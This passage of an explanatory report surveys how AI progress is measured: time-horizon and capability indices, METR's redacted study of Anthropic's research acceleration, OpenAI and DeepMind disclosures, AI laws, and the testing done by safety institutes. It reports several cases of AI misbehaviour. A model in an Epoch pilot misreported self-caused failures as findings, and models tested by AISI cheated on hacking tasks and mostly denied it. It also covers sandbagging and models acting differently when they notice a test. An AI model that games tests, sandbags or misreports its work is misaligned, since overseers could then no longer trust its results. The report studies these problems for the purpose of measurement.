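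METR's hours don't fully avoid this problem, because an extra hour of human work doesn't always make a task equally harder for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

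The time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1 in 21 months, and most of that increase falls in the range that Fithian found nearly flat. Claude Opus 4.6 came 14 months after o1, and even the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is eight times o1's horizon. The later gain was harder and took less time, so METR's chart may understate how much progress sped up.

Tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty, which METR's curve doesn't account for. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* includes this variation and estimates 80% horizons that differ from METR's by a factor of about ten. Its estimated doubling time, 4.3 months, is close to METR's.

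### Equal scores, unequal work

In October 2026, Epoch also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, studying data centres and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about the same information as a new employee, and one attempt at each task without help. Reviewers checked the results against the standards they apply to people. The score is the percentage of requirements the work met, and Epoch would accept the work only at 100%.

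Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%. Hong and colleagues found that models did best at clearly defined work such as coding and worst at tasks needing judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

The next round, in November, covered the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. They were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, but GPT-6.2 Astra again scored 65% on the real tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that no model met Epoch's standard for employees. In October, by contrast, models three points apart on the index had done equally well on the real tasks.

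Chance could explain part of the gap. If the difference between two models varies by 25 points from task to task, its average over 11 tasks is uncertain by 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. A gap of 17 points is a little over twice that. The results also depend on which kinds of work are tested. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a new benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as finance, law and chip design, but was weak at software engineering.

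Epoch also dropped a task of making simple charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably. Dropping it keeps the test useful for comparing the best models, but removes a success from the average. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that models can do, the score could stay near 65% while models take over more of the work. Weather services avoid this problem by calculating the same scores for decades, even for forecasts that have become easy.

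Naam (2026) makes a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He converted index scores into 80% time horizons and compared them with the figures OpenAI and Google had published for AI doing their own staff's work. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap arises because METR gives models self-contained tasks, while real tasks depend on earlier work and may be impossible. But forecasters often use the charts to predict how AI will perform on real work, so a gap of this size matters even if METR measured its own tasks perfectly.

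### Exchange, processing and the missing measurements

Of the three things a weather forecast needs, AI trackers come closest to having exchange. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes METR's results, and outsiders such as Fithian and ErnestScribbler could reanalyse them without joining any organization. But the trackers lack a common standard. The scores that Epoch collects from others often come from models that had different tools, which can change the result. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has built a version of the index with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores aren't comparable with the public version's because too few benchmarks link the two.

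Fitting Epoch's index takes a few seconds. Like a weather analysis, the index uses many imperfect measurements to estimate something nobody can observe directly. A weather centre then uses physical equations to calculate what happens next, but nobody has such equations for AI progress, so more computers would not help much. Ho and colleagues could only extend the past trend, and they point out that this ignores whatever has been driving it.

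Measurement is the weakest part. Trackers have good data on how released models perform on short, checkable tasks, but much less on long projects and work that needs judgement. This makes forecasts hard to check. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By March she thought this was much too conservative. But METR could not reliably distinguish a 24-hour horizon from a 40-hour one with the tasks it was using then.

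Longer tasks let METR test the newest models better, but changing the tasks can make progress appear to speed up or slow down. Meteorologists face the same kind of problem when their instruments change, and they use reanalysis to deal with it. METR can do something similar by giving the new tasks to old models, as long as developers still provide access to those models.

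## What AI companies disclose about their internal progress

Trend trackers can test a model only once its developer gives them access, usually after release. By then the company's staff may have been using it for some time. Frontier developers also know how they divide their computing power and how much AI speeds up their research, and neither shows up in benchmark scores or satellite pictures. In autumn 2026, figures came out on the pace of research inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the three companies' figures can't be compared with one another, and none of the main AI laws requires a company to keep publishing them.

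### Facts that only the companies have

A model can help build its successor before anyone outside the company knows the model exists. In its study of Anthropic, METR therefore dated each model from when most employees could start using it, which let METR include models that Anthropic never released. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that someone who watches only public launches would still be looking at the previous generation.

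The delay matters more when progress is fast. Suppose time horizons double every four months and a company's staff get each model two months before its customers do. The internal model would then have a horizon 1.4 times as long as the best public one. With a six-month delay, it would be 2.8 times as long.

Companies rarely say how they divide their computing power between projects, but OpenAI gave some figures in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). On 7 August, OpenAI restricted where staff could run its Astra model after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall.

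Readers can work out a little more from these percentages than OpenAI stated. If Astra-class models started with 100 units of computing power, they lost 59 and the other models gained about 50. That gain was 17.2%, so the other models started with roughly 290 units, and Astra-class models had about a quarter of the total before the restrictions. But nobody outside OpenAI can convert the units into chips or tell what share of the company's computing power went to this kind of training.

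The third unknown, how much AI speeds up AI research, matters most for forecasts. A forecaster who extends a past trend assumes that whatever drove it will continue at the same pace. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, the trend could steepen, and the first signs would appear inside the companies.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that these staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Anthropic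 could decline individual requests.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a gradable result, so they exclude much of what researchers do, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted this limit in its opening, which described Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

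The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

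Saturated benchmarks are one likely reason for this wide range, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. On an S-shaped curve like Epoch's, a rise in score from 95% to 98% represents as much added capability as a rise from 50% to 72%. When a model scores near the top of a test, a few faulty questions can therefore change its estimated capability a lot.

The estimate also depends on which models are compared, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which makes the later growth look faster. But newer, unreleased models continued the steeper trend, so a single jump is a less plausible explanation than it would have been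 with public models alone.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that, with AI's help, people now ran experiments they used to skip because each took a day or two to set up.

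In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 trial, AI tools made experienced software developers 19% slower, but the developers believed afterwards that they had been 20% faster. Those tools are now long out of date, but people probably still misjudge their own speed.

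Even if an answer of 12 were accurate, progress might only double. Suppose 55% of the time it takes to improve a model is spent on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other 45% on training runs and decisions that take as long as before. The total time then falls to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half of what it was.

### What Anthropic removed

METR chose its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress from better algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers speed up.

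Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

That reliance is considerable because METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second team with the same data might have reached a different figure.

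The missing details about bottlenecks matter especially for forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's report to mean that nothing METR observed would stop progress from accelerating further. He writes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. That extrapolation holds only if there is no bottleneck ahead, and the evidence about bottlenecks is what outsiders can least check.

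Anthropic's risk reports show how much a public version can leave out. In the public report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version that METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, as Brinsa reports. It wrote there that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5.

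This mattered because Anthropic had set its early warning threshold at a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

METR had been more critical of the previous report, from February. It noted that the report relied on internal evaluations, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, all of which the public saw only in summary. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was particularly weak, with problems in its sample size, its wording and the detail of its questions.

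According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold in its safety policy if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold, though she did not take part in METR's study or see the redacted evidence. Her conclusion does not necessarily follow from the study, because METR compared the current pace with Anthropic's average for 2024–25, not with its fastest earlier period.

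In a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A forecaster following only Anthropic's model launches would have missed both statements.

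### Figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI measures its own acceleration in several ways. According to its September report, its research agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. In mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the median at $2,400. The heaviest users reached $23,000, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

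These figures measure how much researchers use AI, and OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with them. More agents can produce more code without producing a better model. The number of experiments per researcher has also reached a record, but OpenAI's computing power grew over the same period, so the increase isn't all due to AI.

The best-known figure in the November report is the success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks that researchers gave them and that would take a person two to four hours. The agents completed an estimated 46% of these tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

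The average success rate therefore depends on which tasks researchers delegate. If those two kinds of work were the only ones, an average of 46% would mean that 39% of the tasks were monitoring. If monitoring grew to 60% of the tasks, the average would rise to 57% without the agents getting any better. This could partly explain the rise since March, because OpenAI found in September that monitoring was among the uses that had grown notably. But it also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work than before, which would tend to lower the average.

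OpenAI also has to decide what counts as success. In the September analysis, an AI classifier judged the outcome of each task and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Counting only unaided work makes a big difference for longer tasks, because over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

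Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own research, according to an October report described in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organizational investment.

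The table shows how little the three results have in common.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measured | METR, using Anthropic's data | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| Unit | Growth rate of an internal index, relative to an earlier rate | Share of tasks that agents complete unaided | Growth of a different internal index; share of code changes that need a person |
| Tasks | Benchmarks with gradable answers | Researchers' own work that takes a person two to four hours | Its own benchmarks and its own code |
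| Period | Since October 2025, against March 2024 to October 2025 | October 2026, against March 2026 | Up to October 2026 |
| Result | About twice as fast | 46%, up from 23% | No significant speed-up; 88% |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures both involve a doubling, but METR estimated a change in the speed of progress, while OpenAI reported how much its agents had improved. A success rate that rises from 23% to 46% in seven months gains about 3.3 percentage points a month. If it had already been rising that fast before March, there would have been no acceleration.

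Google DeepMind's finding concerns speed, like METR's. Anthropic's and Google's indices combine different benchmarks, and Google did its own analysis, so the findings don't show that Anthropic's research accelerated while Google's didn't. AI could also have contributed to a steady rise if each improvement became harder to find and AI's help made up the difference. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

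OpenAI's November report also includes a version of Epoch's index, so all three companies track some kind of combined capability score. Outsiders could at least compare the trends if each company ran its unreleased models on one agreed set of tests and reported the results with their dates, but nothing requires the companies to do this.

### What the laws and pledges require

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require AI developers to report some information. Most of the rules in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The strictest duties in the EU AI Act apply to general-purpose models that could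 cause large-scale harm, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations could do so.

| Law | What the public sees | What officials receive | Deadline for incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A safety framework; a report with each new model; from 2027, a yearly anonymized summary of incidents | Critical safety incidents and summaries of risks from internal use, sent to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
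| RAISE Act (New York) | A safety framework | Critical safety incidents, sent to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| AI Act (EU) | A summary of the training data | Serious incidents, sent to the European Commission's AI Office; technical documentation on request | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code, depending on the harm |

A company's safety framework describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. Because the framework describes a procedure, it can stay the same for a year while the models change completely. An incident report covers a particular failure, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring somebody, so a company whose research doubled in speed without an accident would have no incident to report.

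Weather stations, by contrast, report air pressure every hour, whether or not there is a storm. Meteorologists would learn little about the atmosphere if countries only had to describe their warning procedures and report hurricanes.

California comes closest to requiring companies to report regularly on unreleased models. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. They also cover risk rather than research progress, so a company could judge the risk low, as Anthropic did in August, while its research was speeding up a great deal.

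The technical documentation that the EU requires includes how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Forecasters would like to know this, but the officials who receive it have to keep it confidential. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power over models that a company hasn't released is less certain, because the AI Act exempts some research and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers tests of models that aren't yet on the market.

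Illinois and the White House rely more on auditors. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, resembles the other two state laws. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its framework without measuring how fast its models are improving.

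The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments to the president. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. None of these deadlines is for publishing a measurement of progress, and a company that missed one would not break the law.

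In its September report, OpenAI argued that the law should go further and require it and other companies to track publicly how close they are to recursive self-improvement. It promised to keep publishing in the meantime, but said that its approach would change as its methods improved and that it had to protect security and proprietary information. Because of those changes, its next figures may not be comparable even with its own previous ones.

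### Outside evaluators and the OpenAI dismissals

Until a law requires such measurements, evaluators like METR depend on companies for access. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and could in principle compare what it saw at each. But in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote that it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It also wrote that its need for good working relationships had affected which redactions it objected to, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant.

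In the Anthropic study, METR disclosed that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. These disclosures help readers judge the study, but they don't give METR the power to insist on seeing anything.

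Evaluators also need company employees who can explain the numbers, which became a point of dispute at OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents and found weaknesses in the system as it stood in July. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

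OpenAI said an investigation found that the three employees it fired had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the reason given was the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

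The two accounts are partly compatible. Somebody whose job includes talking to an evaluator could pass on something that company policy forbids, and the two sides could disagree in good faith about where the limit was. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be more careful about what they tell METR, so an evaluator could end up with the same data but less help interpreting it.

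SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks from retaliation for reporting a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act on it. METR, a private non-profit, isn't on that list, so an employee who reported the same concern there would have to rely on other laws for protection.

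## What AI safety institutes and international bodies can measure

Several governments have set up safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Some test models before release. But like private trackers, the institutes depend mostly on developers' consent. The British and American ones also concentrate on threats to security and public safety, so they measure only part of what forecasters want to know.

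### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is a directorate of the government's science and technology department. Its task is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. It was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In autumn 2026 it was renamed again to include "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's current term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's job as making voluntary agreements with developers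 and leading unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The center also compares American systems with those of adversaries.

The US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In June 2026 a House of Representatives committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorize $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

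One director of the centre lost the job in April within days of being hired, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings to please the industry, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

### Access by agreement

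Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. The British institute, AISI, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It relies on agreements, including ones made in 2025 with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, which its director, Beaumont, lists in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025). Developers let the institute send tasks to a model running on their own computers, sometimes before release or with weaker safeguards than customers get. They often don't let it train the model further, though further training can reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss.

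The American terms are similar. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can measure what a model can do rather than what it refuses to do, a distinction that is hard for a private tracker to make with ordinary paid access.

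President Trump added a second, more secretive route in June 2026 with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells security agencies to build classified tests of hacking ability. If a model passes a secret threshold, the government asks its developer for access up to 30 days before "trusted partners" first receive the model. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or prior approval.

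The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models pass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch errors. Weather centres face a milder version of this problem when they score forecasts against their own analyses, but they can check the result against radiosonde measurements. The White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

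Thirty days is also short compared with the time a company may use a model internally. If staff use a model for four months before the first partners get it, the government would have access for only the last month.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The British institute's report is the most useful official source for a forecaster because it tracks the same kinds of tasks over several years. The table lists its main measures.

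| Area | What AISI measured | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Success on tasks for an apprentice | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Hacking | Length of task that models complete half of the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
| Software | Success on tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Biology | Score on open-ended questions, relative to experts with PhDs | 40% lower (2022) | 60% higher |
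| Self-replication | Success on 11 simplified steps towards a model copying itself to other computers | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |
| Safeguards against biological misuse | Time an expert needed to find a method that defeats them for most requests | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

The hacking tasks allow a check on METR's time horizons. AISI used METR's method on its own private tasks and found that the length of the tasks models could complete doubled about every eight months, which it called an upper bound on the doubling time. METR's first paper had found seven months for software tasks. The agreement is encouraging because the two organizations wrote different tasks. AISI relied on experts' estimates of how long its tasks take, but as with METR's figures, the doubling time wouldn't change if the estimates were all off by the same factor.

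The biology scores need more careful reading because they are given relative to experts' scores. Experts scored 38% on the questions, so a result 60% higher is about 61%. On questions about what has gone wrong in a biology experiment, experts scored 44% and the best models did almost 90% better, or nearly 84%. A perfect score would be only 127% better than the experts' score, so this measure will soon be unable to show further improvement in the models.

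AISI also tested whether the models' help is useful in practice. People without a scientific background tried to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a workable set were 4.7 times as high for those using AI as for those with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Such experiments come closer than question sets to measuring real-world effects, but each needs new volunteers, so an institute can't repeat them for every model.

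Forecasters can do little with the charts except read off the trend, because AISI doesn't name the models in them. Without the names, nobody can link AISI's tasks to the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index. AISI says it wanted to show broad trends, not compare developers, and warns against reading the report as a forecast. It also withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks. Some of the points for older models are probably too high, because AISI tested later versions but plotted them at the original release date, which would make progress look slower than it was.

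AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions, but a year later no second one seems to have appeared. Its shorter articles partly make up for this. In 2026 AISI reported that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every few months, faster than its earlier trend. It also named some models, including GPT-5.5, the second to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. In another article, AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

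### A joint test of Kimi K3

The US centre's published assessments for 2026 cover three Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The centre tested Kimi K3 jointly with the British institute, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows in detail what the two can measure.

They gave Kimi K3 two tests in July 2026, a week after its release. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best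 American models reached step 28.5.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the two best models completed it six and seven times. With so few attempts, one success is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%, and six successes with a rate as low as 26%. The average number of steps is better evidence of a gap because it also uses information from the failed attempts.

The institutes also placed Kimi K3 on a combined scale of hacking ability, which they built much as Epoch AI built its index. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a 50% chance would rise to 91%. Kimi K3's position was especially uncertain because it came from ExploitBench alone. The way Moonshot, its developer, hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run.

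In August, Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems were performing. But the centre still publishes on methods. NIST lists a draft guide, open for comment until February 2027, to measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. The halt therefore seems to affect results for particular models, which forecasters need most.

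### Ten members comparing their methods

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links the institutes. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

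China is not a member, but the Kimi K3 test shows that other countries can still measure a Chinese model once it is on sale or its weights are public. They can't learn about Chinese companies' unreleased models this way.

The network has run at least three joint testing exercises. These are the closest AI equivalent to calibrating instruments against each other, which meteorologists do by flying several kinds of radiosonde on one balloon. In the first exercise, a pilot in November 2024, members tested the same model and recorded their settings, such as limits on the length of its answers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports that this let them discuss how differences in method had changed the results. Members also ran the tests on two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company), to see how well the tools worked together.

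The second exercise examined whether models keep to safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described it in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The teams gave two open-weight models translated requests in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The requests covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the safeguards. Both an AI model and people graded the answers.

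Both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader varied with the language and the kind of harm, which makes the differences in safeguards harder to interpret. For example, a model might refuse 90% of harmful requests in English and 80% in Kiswahili. If the grader missed half of the harmful answers in Kiswahili, the measured refusal rate would be 90% in both languages, and only the human grading could reveal the difference.

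A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025). According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

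Nine of the ten members took part in both the second and third exercises. Neither *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) nor AISI names the United States as a participant, although most leading developers are American. The US centre has worked directly with the British institute instead.

In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make settings and scoring comparable, and get a model's best performance, as well as what records to keep. The guide doesn't commit anybody to testing a model or reporting a score. WMO's technical commissions write the same kind of rules, but WMO's members must at least give reasons for departing from them, and they send in readings every day.

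### How much a score depends on the test

AISI directly measured the effect of one setting, the scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. Its staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model. This raised the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, with no change to the model itself. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the best models' success on apprentice-level tasks rose by about 40 points, or roughly two points a month. On that rough comparison, the better scaffold had about the same effect as five months of progress, so two teams that tested the same model with different scaffolds could easily disagree about how fast AI was advancing.

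AISI's best scaffold also needed only about 13% of a basic one's computing budget to reach a 25% success rate. An institute with little money may therefore underestimate a model's abilities, because it can afford neither the staff to improve the scaffold nor the long runs that would partly make up for a poor one.

Models can also get the right answer by cheating. When the British institute checked five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks, it found that all five had cheated and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Testers have some choice in how to score such runs. If a model succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts and cheated in 10 of those 50, its success rate is 50% if the cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 44% if the testers throw those runs out. Success rates can be compared over time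 only if testers make the same choice every time and catch the same share of the cheating.

Tests would err in the opposite direction if a model deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can do this when told to. It then searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no written reasoning that mentioned an intention to underperform, although in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. The search would have missed any sandbagging that didn't appear in the written reasoning. Meteorologists have to correct for instruments that drift or read too warm in sunlight, but instruments such as radiosondes don't change their behavior in response to being tested.

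### Panels that weigh evidence from others

Three international projects assess AI without running a testing programme. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 independent experts, nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations, guided the second edition, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026). In AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), Bengio says the aim is to give decision-makers "rigorous evidence" and to update a shared understanding of how fast AI is changing.

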